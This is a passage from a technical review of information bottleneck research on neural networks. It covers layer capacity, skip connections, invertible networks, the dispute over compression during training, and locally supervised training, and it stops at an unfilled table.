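A convolutional layer, which applies the same filters to every patch of an image, is an example of parts in parallel. Foggo and Yu assume that the patches do not overlap, are statistically independent and have the same variances. The layer's capacity is then the number of patches times the capacity of a small fully connected layer that takes one patch as input. With two filters and 100 patches like the four-component input above, the capacity is about 196 bits. It would be lower for a real photograph, because neighbouring patches resemble each other.

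How this capacity compares with a fully connected layer's depends on how one counts the weights. The convolutional layer uses its filters 100 times, but Foggo and Yu count each filter's squared weights toward F only once. A fully connected layer of 200 units with the same F = 2 must spread that total over the whole image, and its capacity is only about 5.5 bits. If F instead counts every use of a shared weight, both layers get F = 200 and have the same capacity.

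### Skip connections and invertible networks

A narrow layer limits how much information a later layer can receive only if everything that reaches the later layer passes through the narrow one. If a skip connection provides a second route, the limit is the sum of what the two routes can carry. For example, if one route is a layer of two binary units and the other is a skip connection that carries 1,000 binary values, the layer where they join can receive up to 1,002 bits.

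*A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) reports that after a skip connection was added from the third to the fifth layer of a small network, the estimated information about the input was higher in the fifth layer than in the fourth. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) reports the same effect in a network that marks regions in images and merges skip connections at four points. Foggo and Yu leave skip connections, dropout, pooling and normalisation to future work.

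Some networks take this to the extreme and discard nothing before their final step. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier from blocks that anyone can run backwards. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b. Leaving aside a reversible rearrangement of the values, it outputs

$$(a,\ b) \longmapsto (b,\ a + F(b)).$$

Because the output contains b, we can undo the step by computing F(b) again and subtracting it. F itself need not be reversible. In this network, F contains ReLUs and a middle layer with a quarter of the channels of the layers around it, but the block loses no information because b also passes around F unchanged. The narrow layer therefore does not limit how much information the network lets through, even though it looks like a bottleneck when considered alone.

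Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared them with two standard designs.

| Network | Keeps all information until the final step | Error, % | Weights, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 24.7 | 26 |
| RevNet | no | 25.2 | 28 |
| i-RevNet (a) | yes | 24.7 | 181 |
| i-RevNet (b) | yes | 26.7 | 29 |

A network can therefore classify accurately on a hard task without discarding any information about its input until the end, when it averages over positions and projects the result onto the classes. Matching the ResNet's accuracy took about seven times as many weights. With a similar number of weights, the error was two percentage points higher, a gap that Jacobsen and colleagues think further tuning could reduce. The experiment does not show that ordinary networks keep all the information in their input, or that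 discarding some of it brings no benefit.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the layers of version (b), using 100 of the classes. Both a linear classifier and one that looked up the nearest training example became more accurate with depth, so usable information about the class increased even though mutual information with the input stayed constant. At the last layer, about 200 principal components were enough to classify almost as well as with all of them.

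The network also behaved almost like one with a bottleneck. For a typical image, 1,000 directions of change in the input, out of roughly 150,000, accounted for 80% of the output's total squared sensitivity, and 10,000 accounted for 97%. The rest of the image survives as very small variations in the output. A computer can recover them with a relative error of about three parts in a million because its arithmetic is nearly exact. A modest amount of noise would make most of them unrecoverable, just as it leaves the weak components without power in water-filling.

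Language models appear to preserve their input without any special design. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for almost all weights of a transformer, the standard design for such models, two different prompts never lead to exactly the same final state. They also proved that ordinary training does not change this. When they compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, they found no two identical states. The result applies only to text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the same networks are not reversible for arbitrary inputs.

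The proof also assumes exact real numbers. If each state instead consists of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each, and the vocabulary has 128,256 word pieces, there are more possible prompts of 1,932 pieces than possible states. Some of those prompts must share a state, though nobody may ever find such a pair.

### Choosing the width and depth of a graph network

*How Wide and How Deep?* (You, Zheng and Cartlidge, 2025) describes an attempt to use capacity to choose an architecture before training. It deals with graph neural networks, which process linked items, such as papers that cite each other. In each layer, every item combines its neighbours' values with its own. As depth increases, information from more items has to fit into a vector of fixed size, a problem known as over-squashing.

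For a graph with n items and L layers, You and colleagues give the capacity in nats as

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ln\!\big(n\,w_{l-1}\,\sigma_{S_l}^2\big),$$

where w is the width of a layer and σ²_S reflects how the layer mixes neighbouring items. Their program maximises φ under constraints intended to prevent too much compression. They report better results than the usual settings on all nine data sets. The accuracy of a standard graph network rose from 80.8% to 83.7% on Cora, a small citation network, and from 73.3% to 76.0% on a graph of 111 million papers.

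The theory behind these gains is weak. φ is the entropy of a single entry in the last layer, not mutual information, and is calculated on the assumption that the entries are Gaussian. For continuous values, this entropy depends on scale, so doubling every activation adds one bit of entropy but no information about the graph.

The dependence on width comes from a questionable step. You et al. assume starting weights that keep the signal's variance constant from layer to layer, and conclude that the mean squared weight is 1. But under their own variance formula, constant variance requires a mean squared weight of 1/(n w σ²_S). With that value, every term in the sum becomes ln 1, or zero, so φ is the same for all widths and depths.

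Adding up the layers' capacities is also hard to justify, because the layers are in series. It is partly defensible because, as *Mutual information estimation for graph convolutional neural networks* (2022) explains, every layer of a graph network uses the links again, so the layers do not form a simple chain and later ones can pick up new information. Still, the final layer cannot carry more information than its own capacity allows, however many layers precede it.

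One of the constraints uses a separate estimate of the information that passes between neighbouring layers of widths s and q, ln(sq/(s + q)) nats. The estimate is zero for two layers of width 2, even though a layer that holds the coins A and C can pass both bits to another layer of width 2 by copying them. For two layers of 1,000 units, it is only 9 bits. The estimate is low because it models all dependence between the layers as a single shared factor of limited strength.

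This leaves a rule of thumb that favours wide layers without abrupt changes in width, and the experiments don't show that capacity explains its success. On Citeseer, another citation network, the program chose four layers with an average width of about 3,200. For the baselines, You and colleagues searched widths only up to 2,048, and the baseline accuracy of 70.7% is the same as they report elsewhere for a single layer of width 16. A fairer test would compare the program's choices with other networks of similar size.

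### What a ceiling rules out

A valid upper limit on the information a structure can let through proves that the structure cannot do certain things. Eight binary units have only 256 states, so they cannot represent each of 1,000 people with a different state. If a classifier's only route passes through two binary units, it can give at most four different answers, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy cannot exceed 40%. These conclusions do not depend on the choice of estimator, bin width or probe.

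Mutual information is an average over inputs, so a low ceiling on a layer's mutual information does not guarantee that the layer reveals little about every individual input. For example, a binary unit that switches on for exactly one person in 1,000 carries only about 0.01 bits on average, but it identifies that person completely when it switches on.

An upper limit on capacity also doesn't show how much of that capacity a network uses. Kuratov and colleagues adjusted a single input vector so that a small language model would reproduce a given text. On average, the vector supplied about 2,120 bits, or 6% of its 32,768-bit limit.

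The limit on how much information a structure can carry also doesn't determine what that information is about. A binary unit can carry a full bit about the three coins in 70 ways, from copying coin A to indicating whether an odd number of the coins came up 1.

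## Do layers lose information about the input as training goes on, and does structure decide it?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that a layer's information about the input falls during training, and that this helps explain why neural networks do well on new data. The limit that a network's structure sets on this information does not change during training, so it cannot explain such a fall. Much of the later work on the information plane began as an attempt to confirm or refute the 2017 findings.

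### The dispute over activation functions

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small fully connected networks with tanh units on a synthetic task, classifying strings of 12 binary digits into two classes. They sorted the activations into bins and plotted each layer's information about the input and the target after each epoch (one pass through the training data). At first the layers gained information about the target while the error fell. Then, over a longer phase, they lost information about the input but kept what they had about the target. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight update from a small random batch of examples.

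Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the experiment with ReLU units instead of tanh units, and the compression phase disappeared. They argued that the shape of the tanh curve had caused the compression. As weights grow, a tanh unit's output approaches −1 or 1, and many different outputs end up in the same outermost bin. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so its values do not pile up in an outermost bin.

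They had two further objections, summarised in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (Darlow and Storkey, 2019). A deep network without activation functions did well on new data without compressing. ReLU networks also trained without compressing, even though they went from a stage in which weight updates were largely consistent across batches to one in which noise dominated. If that is right, noisy training is not enough to cause compression.

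Part of the argument took place in public peer review. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused their critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and produced a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Noshad and colleagues then applied their own estimator to the disputed ReLU network and found both phases. Of the 21 studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list from Geiger's review, six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. These counts don't resolve the disagreement, because the studies used different estimators, which respond to different things.

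### Exact values in quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the argument by training networks in which the information didn't have to be estimated. After each layer, their program rounds every activation to one of 2ᵏ evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest activations in that layer, and passes on only the rounded values. The error signal stays at full precision, because a rounded function has no slope for training to follow. On the synthetic task, they could run all 4,096 possible inputs through the network, count the resulting patterns, and calculate the information exactly. Because the rounding happens inside the network, later layers can't use the differences it removes, as they might when activations are binned only afterward for measurement.

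They trained networks with 8-bit activations, which have 256 levels, for 8,000 epochs and averaged 50 runs.

| Layer | Network with tanh units | Network with ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Fitting, then compression | Fitting, then compression |
| Last hidden layer | Fitting, then compression | Fitting only |
| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant | Fitting, with little or no compression |

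Both sides had therefore been right about their own networks. Binning alone did not produce the compression seen with tanh units, and a failure of the estimator was not the only reason it was absent with ReLU units. The output of any classifier should compress as the classifier grows confident, because its probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and use fewer levels. The saturation that Saxe and colleagues described probably explains the compression in the tanh layer too. When rounding is part of the network, outputs crowded near −1 or 1 actually become identical, so the next layer cannot distinguish them.

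The ReLU network also shows that a layer can discard information about its input without compressing, which in this dispute means losing information over the course of training. Its hidden layers carried less than the full 12 bits from the start, because a ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, but the amount did not go down as training went on.

At 32-bit precision, the networks lost almost no information between layers. More layers lost information at 4 bits, and the curves looked like those from binning, but the networks also fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues infer that coarse binning leaves out information that a network needs.

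Width mattered as well. They trained a ReLU network on MNIST with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units, and saw small compression phases around epoch 1,500. This was the only MNIST network whose hidden layers measurably lost information about the input, and it was so narrow that its accuracy peaked at about 90%. Networks whose narrowest layer was wider, or that had no narrow layer, reached more than 95%, and their hidden layers kept the maximum information about the input throughout training. The MNIST information values are exact only for the particular set of images used, which is small compared with the number of possible patterns.

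Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, constrained the weights during learning, which is another way to make the information calculable. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, summarise the result as showing that compression can happen even with ReLU units if the input contains both relevant and irrelevant information. The activation function therefore cannot fully explain compression, although weights constrained this way may not behave like ordinary ones.

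### Photographs and larger networks

Exact calculation is out of reach for a network that classifies photographs. Darlow and Storkey studied a ResNet, a convolutional network with skip connections, using a variant of the ReLU. They split 270,000 small images into three equal parts: one to train the network, one to train decoders, and one to take the measurements. Each decoder was a model that generates an image pixel by pixel, given the activations of one layer. If q(x|t) is the probability that it assigns to the true image x after seeing the activations t, then

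$$I(X;T) \ge H(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(X \mid T)].$$

The entropy of the images, H(X), is unknown but constant during training, so the bound rises and falls with the second term.

The bound rose for the first 5 to 10 epochs and then fell until training ended at epoch 200. It fell by 267, 120 and 67 nats (about 385, 173 and 97 bits) in the three layers that compressed, ordered from earliest to latest. A decoder of the same type given no activations needed about 11,000 bits to specify an image, so the largest drop was only 3.5% of that.

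A fall in the bound could also mean that the information had become harder for this decoder to extract. The decoders were not fully trained either, even though each took about 15 days on one graphics processor. The images they generated do suggest a real loss of irrelevant detail. Images decoded from a late layer of the trained network showed cars and trucks in different colours and horses against different backgrounds, but the objects were still recognisable. In the layer with the largest drop, however, hardly anything changed except the overall hue, so the number of bits lost was a poor guide to how much of the picture's content had gone.

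Darlow and Storkey also trained the network as an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its own input. Every part of the input is relevant to this task, yet the layers still compressed it. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder learns a representation that is easier to decode, even if some information is lost. So compression alone is not evidence that a layer is discarding what the task does not need.

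Dropout offers another way to study practical networks, because it already adds noise during training. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, first proved that the usual kind, which switches units off at random, does not help. The pattern B of units left on has at most N bits of entropy in a network with N units. For the resulting activations Z,

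$$I(X;Z) \ge I(X;Z \mid B) - H(B).$$

There is always some chance that every unit stays on. The layer is then an ordinary deterministic one, and its information is infinite even after subtracting up to N bits.

Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each activation by a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on 1. Adilova and colleagues proved that this makes the information finite, provided that the activations are bounded and do not crowd too closely around zero. Doubling every activation also doubles the noise, so the information stays the same. A network therefore cannot appear to compress simply because its activations shrink, as it can when a fixed amount of noise is added.

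Adilova and colleagues measured the dropout layer in two networks trained on MNIST and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their estimator showed clear compression in all three networks, but binning showed none at any bin size. Either the loss of information does not show up as activations moving closer together, or there were too few examples for binning to detect it, and they leave both possibilities open.

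Adilova and colleagues also varied the size of the network, using a form of dropout in which the network learns how much noise to add and is penalized for information about the input. With a light penalty, the full-size network took in a lot of information and then lost much of it. A network with a quarter of the filters did not compress at all. Its information rose throughout training until it reached the level at which the larger network had finished. Adilova and colleagues conjecture that compression is visible only if the network first takes in enough information, so that the penalty determines how much information the network ends up with and its capacity determines how it reaches that amount. Two sizes of network on one data set are limited evidence for this conjecture, but the results do show that a narrower network can compress less during training without ending up with more information.

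### Training 375 networks with binary layers

The most systematic study uses neither noise nor decoders. Nothnagel and Geiger trained networks with binary units in their fully connected hidden layers. In nearly all of these networks, they measured only layers narrow enough for the available number of examples. They ran 125 experiments three times each, which gave 375 networks, and trained each network for 3,000 epochs. They varied the architecture and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The data were Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's synthetic task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

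They summarised each layer's course with a compression factor,

$$\varrho = \frac{I_{\max} - I_{\text{end}}}{I_{\max}},$$

where I_max is the layer's highest information about the input in any epoch and I_end is its average over the last 50 epochs. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6 has a factor of 25%. In a large majority of the experiments the factor was at least that high, so compression was common. The factor doesn't require a separate late phase, though. It is positive whenever a layer ends below its peak, even if its information is rising again at the end.

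In the networks whose training Nothnagel and Geiger plot, information about the input peaked in the first epoch, with no initial rise. They attribute this to the random starting weights, which produce random, highly varied binary patterns. In a network with real-valued units, small starting weights produce small activations, which fall into only a few bins. The initial rise in many earlier studies may therefore result from binning small activations.

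After the first epoch, the networks changed in different ways. A plain network on MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units, compressed strongly within the first hundred epochs and reached 96.8% accuracy. Its last hidden layer ended with just over log₂ 10 bits of information about the input, so it was using little more than one pattern for each of the ten digits. In a smaller network on FashionMNIST, the last hidden layer lost information and then regained it, until it held nearly as much as the layer before. By then it did little more than re-code that layer's patterns and was probably redundant. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which reached only 53.3% accuracy, lost information about the input before it gained much about the target, the reverse of the order Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described.

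Structure affected how much a layer compressed. In the small network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, later layers compressed less than earlier ones. The last hidden layer compressed more when the part of the network before it was more powerful. This fits the conjecture about dropout networks, since a layer that receives more information can lose more. Stronger weight decay also increased compression on the synthetic task and CIFAR-10, but less clearly on the other two data sets.

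### Does compression go with better accuracy?

To find out, Nothnagel and Geiger ranked the networks in each group by how much information about the input a layer retained at the end of training, and by accuracy on data held back from training. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A negative value means that networks that retained less information tended to be more accurate. The table shows the values for the last hidden layer. LeNet5 is a small convolutional network, a bottleneck network has one narrow layer near its end, and an hourglass network widens again after the narrow layer.

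| Network | What varied | Synthetic | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small layers | Weight decay | 0.546 | | | |
| Plain | Weight decay | | −0.761 | −0.360 | |
| Small | Weight decay | | 0.378 | 0.768 | |
| LeNet5 | Weight decay | | −0.573 | −0.286 (not significant) | −0.642 |
| Small LeNet5 | Weight decay | | | | −0.262 (not significant) |
| Bottleneck | Width | | 0.682 | 0.857 | |
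| Hourglass | Width | | 0.782 | 0.604 | |
| LeNet5 with other widths | Width | | | | 0.490 |

In all five groups where width varied, the correlation was positive, meaning that more compression went with lower accuracy. The narrow layer in the bottleneck and hourglass networks had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units. Nothnagel and Geiger do not say that weight decay was fixed in these groups, but it can hardly have varied much. Testing all eleven weight-decay settings at each of the five widths would take 55 experiments per group, or 220 for the four groups, and there were only 125 in total. The published p-values also match groups of 15 networks, which is three runs at each of the five widths.

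Width alone could produce much of this correlation. A layer of two binary units limits every later layer to two bits of information and, with ten classes, limits accuracy to 40%, so the three networks with that width should come last in both rankings. This would give a correlation of about 0.48 even if information and accuracy were unrelated in the other 12 networks. The reported values are higher, so the wider networks must contribute too, perhaps for a similar reason. These results show that too narrow a layer reduces both information and accuracy, but not whether losing information during training harms a network that is wide enough for the task.

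The groups with a fixed architecture are better evidence on that question, but their correlations between information and accuracy differ in sign. Among plain networks on MNIST, stronger weight decay left more information in the last hidden layer and lowered accuracy, which explains the correlation of −0.761. Nothnagel and Geiger call the increase in information surprising and do not explain it. In the small network on FashionMNIST, information and accuracy both rose with mild weight decay and fell when it became too strong, so the correlation was positive.

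Their general explanation is that a layer can lose information in two ways: by shedding what is irrelevant, or by failing at the task. The chain from target to input to layer makes this precise, because it implies that

$$I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T \mid Y).$$

The first term is the information the layer carries about the target, and the second is any other information it carries about the input. Suppose the target is coin A and a layer holds coins A and C. Losing either coin takes the layer from two bits to one, so the compression factor is 50% in both cases. The layer still gives the right answer every time if it loses C, but it can only guess if it loses A. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the information about the target.

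Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, rewrites the bottleneck objective as the irrelevant information that a layer keeps plus (β − 1) times the relevant information that it is missing, apart from a constant. With β above 1, the objective penalises both. A reduction in I(X;T) alone does not show whether a layer has removed irrelevant information or lost information that the task needs.

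### How much comes from the architecture?

Armano also argues that fitting comes from the training procedure, while compression usually comes from the architecture, because layers tend to have fewer units towards the output. The two would then happen together instead of one after the other. His article supports this position without experiments, and it does not separate the loss of information from one layer to the next from the loss within a layer during training. Narrowing layers explain why later layers can carry less information than earlier ones. But the widths stay the same throughout training, so they cannot by themselves explain why the information in a given layer goes down. They can only limit how far training has to reduce it, or how much there is to lose.

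To separate what the architecture imposes from what training adds, one can compare trained weights with random weights in a layer of the same shape. Spiridonov and colleagues did this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They took the patches of signal that each layer reads, fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from the layer's output, and calculated

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{variance of the patches}}.$$

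A value of 1 means perfect recovery. The value measures how much information a linear decoder can use about a layer's own input, not about the original photograph. The measurements come from trained networks, so they cannot show whether there was a compression phase during training.

In seven of the nine networks, among layers whose filters cover more than one position, recovery fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. A layer's effective compression predicted recovery better than its depth did. Effective compression is the number of principal components that hold 98% of the variance in the layer's input, divided by the number of outputs. Wherever this ratio was below 1, recovery was almost perfect, even deep in the network. Because the ratio depends on how varied a layer's input is as well as on the layer's size, it also explains differences between layers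 of the same size. Four layers of one network all had 1,152 inputs and 128 outputs per patch, but their recovery values were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and their effective compression was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, respectively.

Spiridonov and colleagues also included versions of two of the networks trained on smaller images, for a total of 13 models. Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones changed average recovery only slightly. The trained weights did worse in 10 of the 13 models, but the differences ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, and several were too small to distinguish from the effect of choosing another decoder. The average change was small because two effects opposed each other. Giving random weights the directions that the trained weights respond to improved recovery in 11 models, while making random units fire as rarely as the trained ones reduced it in all 13.

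Training still matters, because the random layer received its input from trained layers. Recovery in the last layer was 0.93 when the network learned to sort images into 10 classes, and 0.49 when the same architecture learned 100 classes. Averaged across the layers, the difference between the two tasks was almost the same with random weights as with trained weights, so most of it came from what the earlier layers had learned to output. The architecture sets the number of outputs, but training strongly affects how much information has to pass through them.

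Some recent work describes training in phases without measuring information. In *Training deep physics-informed Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, Rigas, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2025) train networks to solve differential equations. These networks learn a separate curve for each connection, instead of a single weight followed by a fixed activation function. To identify phases, they track the error, how steeply the network's output varies with its input, and the signal-to-noise ratio of the error signal across batches.

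In tests on one equation with 12 hidden layers, the standard design went through a fitting phase and then stalled: the noise fluctuated strongly and the error stopped improving. A design with gates and adjustable skip connections went on to a further phase in which the error dropped sharply. This happened at all three widths tested, and sooner in the wider networks. Rigas and colleagues present the result as strong evidence from information bottleneck theory for why their design works. It is good evidence that architecture can determine whether training stalls, but it doesn't establish that the layers lost information. Saxe and colleagues had already found ReLU networks that underwent a change in gradient noise without compressing, so a phase identified from gradients is not a measurement of information loss.

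## What do the other layers learn when one part is restricted?

Restricting one part of a network also changes what the other layers learn. Later layers can use only what the restricted part passes on. Earlier layers are affected because the error signal that trains them travels back through the restricted part.

### Both routes in a linear network

Both routes appear in a network small enough to solve by hand. The input is three uncorrelated features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with variance one (such an input is called whitened). The target is three numbers, y₁ = 3x₁, y₂ = 2x₂ and y₃ = x₃. The network is linear. A weight matrix W₁ maps the input to a hidden layer, and a second matrix W₂ maps the hidden layer to the guess, W₂W₁x. An input feature together with the target it determines is a mode. The strengths of the modes, 3, 2 and 1, are the singular values of the matrix Σ of covariances between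 target and input. Rotating the input and the output turns any other whitened data with these singular values into the same problem.

If training takes very small steps to reduce half the average squared error, the weights change according to

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{\top}(\Sigma - W_2W_1), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma - W_2W_1)\,W_1^{\top}.$$

The term in brackets is the remaining error. In the first equation, W₂ᵀ multiplies this error, so it reaches W₁ only through W₂. In the second, W₁ᵀ multiplies it, so W₂ can learn only about directions that W₁ passes on.

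Suppose that one direction in the hidden layer carries a single mode of strength s, with a small weight leading into it and an equal weight leading out. Their product u is the strength that the network has learned so far. The equations reduce to

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/u_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

where u₀ is the starting value. Learning is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up, and levels off at s. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published this S-shaped curve in 2013, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. A mode reaches half its strength at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), so stronger modes come first. The table uses u₀ = 0.001.

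| Strength of the mode | Time to half strength, three hidden units | Time to half strength, two hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 3.45 | never |

With two hidden units, the two strong modes take up both directions. Any small weight that still connects x₃ to one of those directions then shrinks, because its growth rate is the strength of x₃'s mode minus the strength of the mode already there, which is either 1 − 3 or 1 − 2. By the same rule, a network that had settled on the modes of strength 3 and 1 would not stay there, because a trace of the strength-2 mode would grow at a rate of 2 − 1. The trained network outputs 3x₁, 2x₂ and 0, which accounts for 13 of the 14 units of variance in the target.

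The error signal determines which mode drops out. This could not have been predicted from capacity, because all three features have the same variance, so with a little noise in the layer, any two of them would give the same information about the input.

If a layer of three units is added before the narrow one, it can represent all three features, but its error signal comes back through two units that carry only the strong modes. If the starting weights are small, the weights from x₃ therefore stay small in this layer too, even though the layer itself is not restricted.

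Blocking the error signal has a different effect from narrowing the layer. If W₁ keeps random values and only W₂ learns, W₂ still makes the best use of the two directions it receives, but training hasn't selected those directions. Averaged over random choices of W₁, the network accounts for two thirds of the variance, or 9.3 units instead of 13.

### Training each block on its own loss

When researchers block the error signal in larger networks, they usually give the early layers a substitute goal. They divide the network into blocks, attach a small classifier to each, and train each block to help its own classifier predict the label, with no error signal passing between blocks. This needs less memory than end-to-end training, in which the error at the output corrects every layer, and some researchers also consider it closer to how the brain learns.

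Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, compared end-to-end and local training of a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. With end-to-end training, the test error was 7.37%. With local training, the error grew as they divided the network into more blocks.

| Blocks | Error, %, with a linear classifier on each block | Error, %, with a larger classifier | Error, %, with a larger classifier and a decoder |
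|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.30 | 8.69 | 8.13 |
| 4 | 16.07 | 11.48 | 8.64 |
| 8 | 21.19 | 14.17 | 11.40 |
| 16 | 24.59 | 16.21 | 14.23 |

To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on every layer of the networks with linear classifiers. The new classifiers did much better on the first block or two of the locally trained networks than on the same layers of the end-to-end network. Later blocks of the locally trained networks added little, while the end-to-end network improved all the way through and overtook them.

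Wang and colleagues also estimated how much information each layer holds about the input image and its label, using a decoder to reconstruct the image and a convolutional network to predict the label. In the end-to-end network, information about the label stayed level from layer to layer while information about the input gradually fell. In the locally trained networks, both dropped within the first few blocks. They conclude that a block trained on a local objective discards information that its own classifier cannot use but later blocks could.

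As with Darlow and Storkey's decoders, a drop may only mean that the information has become harder to extract. This distinction matters less for accuracy, because the later blocks are also trained to extract information. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, tested how much later blocks can recover in a 50-layer ResNet. They kept the early blocks of a locally trained network, up to the point where linear classifiers stopped improving, and retrained everything after that point end to end. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.9% to 90.8%, while a network trained end to end throughout reached 94.8%. The retrained layers therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap, whether the missing information had been lost or had only become harder to extract.

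Extra depth also helped little under local training with linear classifiers. Replacing an 11-layer VGG, a plain convolutional network, with the 50-layer ResNet raised accuracy only from 89.3% to 89.9%, compared with 91.5% to 94.7% under end-to-end training.

Sakamoto and Sato illustrate the loss with points in a plane. Points of one class lie at distance 3 from the origin, mostly to the right, and points of the other lie at distance 1, mostly to the left. Distance separates the classes perfectly, but a linear classifier can't use it and relies on horizontal position, where the classes overlap. Suppose the first layer is a 2 × 2 matrix with a penalty on large weights, and its only error signal comes from this classifier. The signal strengthens the horizontal direction, but nothing opposes the penalty in the vertical direction, so the vertical weights shrink towards zero. A point horizontally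 near the middle could then belong to either class, because no later layer can recover its distance from the origin.

In exact arithmetic, the information survives until the vertical weights are zero, because the map is reversible until then. Sakamoto and Sato note that on a real computer the information disappears somewhat earlier, when the differences become smaller than the machine's precision.

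### Do layers take on different roles?

Sakamoto and Sato also followed the layers during training, using the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (nHSIC) instead of mutual information. Roughly, nHSIC is high when examples that are similar in the input, or in the labels, are also similar in a layer. It is not in bits, and like the kernel estimates of entropy, it depends on how the kernel measures closeness.

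In LeNet5, the two kinds of training looked much the same on MNIST but differed on CIFAR-10. With local training on CIFAR-10, the first layer's dependence on both the input and the label rose and then fell, and accuracy was 59.2% instead of 62.5%. Replacing the linear classifier on that layer with a two-layer one removed the fall, which fits the example of the points in the plane.

In an 18-layer ResNet, the middle layers became less dependent on both the input and the label under end-to-end and local training alike. The same happened in the last layers with local training, but with end-to-end training they became only slightly less dependent on the input and stayed strongly dependent on the label. Sakamoto and Sato call the end-to-end pattern layer-role differentiation, meaning that some layers compress while others stay dependent on the label. This is possible because the error signal coordinates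 the layers. Local training repeats the same optimisation at every layer, so every layer does much the same thing.

There is good evidence that layers behave differently, but the fall in the middle layers' nHSIC with the label cannot be mostly a loss of information about the label. The end-to-end network reached 93.9% accuracy. With ten equally common classes, Fano's inequality implies that its last layer carried at least about 2.8 of the 3.3 bits about the label, and the data-processing inequality implies that every earlier layer carried at least as much. Most of the apparent loss must therefore be a change in how the examples are arranged. Sakamoto and Sato point out that nHSIC with the label does not measure how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes, and that test accuracy did not drop while the values were falling.

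Local training is attractive for transparency because, if a designer gives each layer its own goal, nobody has to work out afterwards what the layer is for. Sakamoto and Sato mention this advantage, but add that current methods give every layer the same goal, so stacking layers gains little. If every layer is trained to predict the label, a person cannot use that goal to distinguish one layer's role from another's.

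### Should a local loss reward information about the input or penalise it?

If local training fails because early blocks discard too much, rewarding them for keeping more should help. Wang and colleagues tried this. They wanted each block to keep as much information about the input as possible, apart from information about nuisances. Because that part is hard to estimate, they replaced their loss with an upper bound,

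$$-\lambda_1\, I(h;x) - \lambda_2\, I(h;y),$$

where h is the block's output and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that are not negative. This is nearly the reverse of the information bottleneck objective, since it rewards information about the input. In practice, the decoder's reconstruction error stands in for the first term and the local classifier's error for the second.

Comparing the last two columns of the table of errors isolates the effect of the decoder, because the larger classifiers have the same design in both. With four blocks, adding the decoder cut the error from 11.48% to 8.64%. A different form of the second term, which compares examples with one another, reduced the error for 16 blocks further, to 12.75%. The best weight on predicting the label was small for early blocks and larger for later ones, so a good local scheme had to reintroduce some of the difference in roles between blocks.

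Taken literally, the bound implies that a block can minimise the loss by copying its input, which preserves the maximum of both kinds of information but does nothing useful. This does not happen in the experiments because the local classifier is too small to predict the label from a copy of the image. The classifier's limits, which are not in the formula, force the block to do useful work. The method therefore makes more sense as a way to reward usable information than mutual information.

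Sakamoto and Sato added a different reward, for nHSIC with the input, to the local loss of the 18-layer ResNet. As intended, the falls disappeared and dependence on both input and label rose in every layer, but all the layers still behaved alike and accuracy got worse. Smaller rewards did not improve on ordinary local training either.

Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, did the opposite and penalised information. Each layer's loss was its local classifier's error plus a small multiple of the layer's entropy, estimated by the kernel measure that in effect counts clusters. For a deterministic network, they treated this entropy as the information the layer receives from the previous layer. They compared the method with end-to-end training and with a local loss that had no penalty.

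| Network and data | Accuracy, %, end to end | Accuracy, %, local loss | Accuracy, %, local loss with entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
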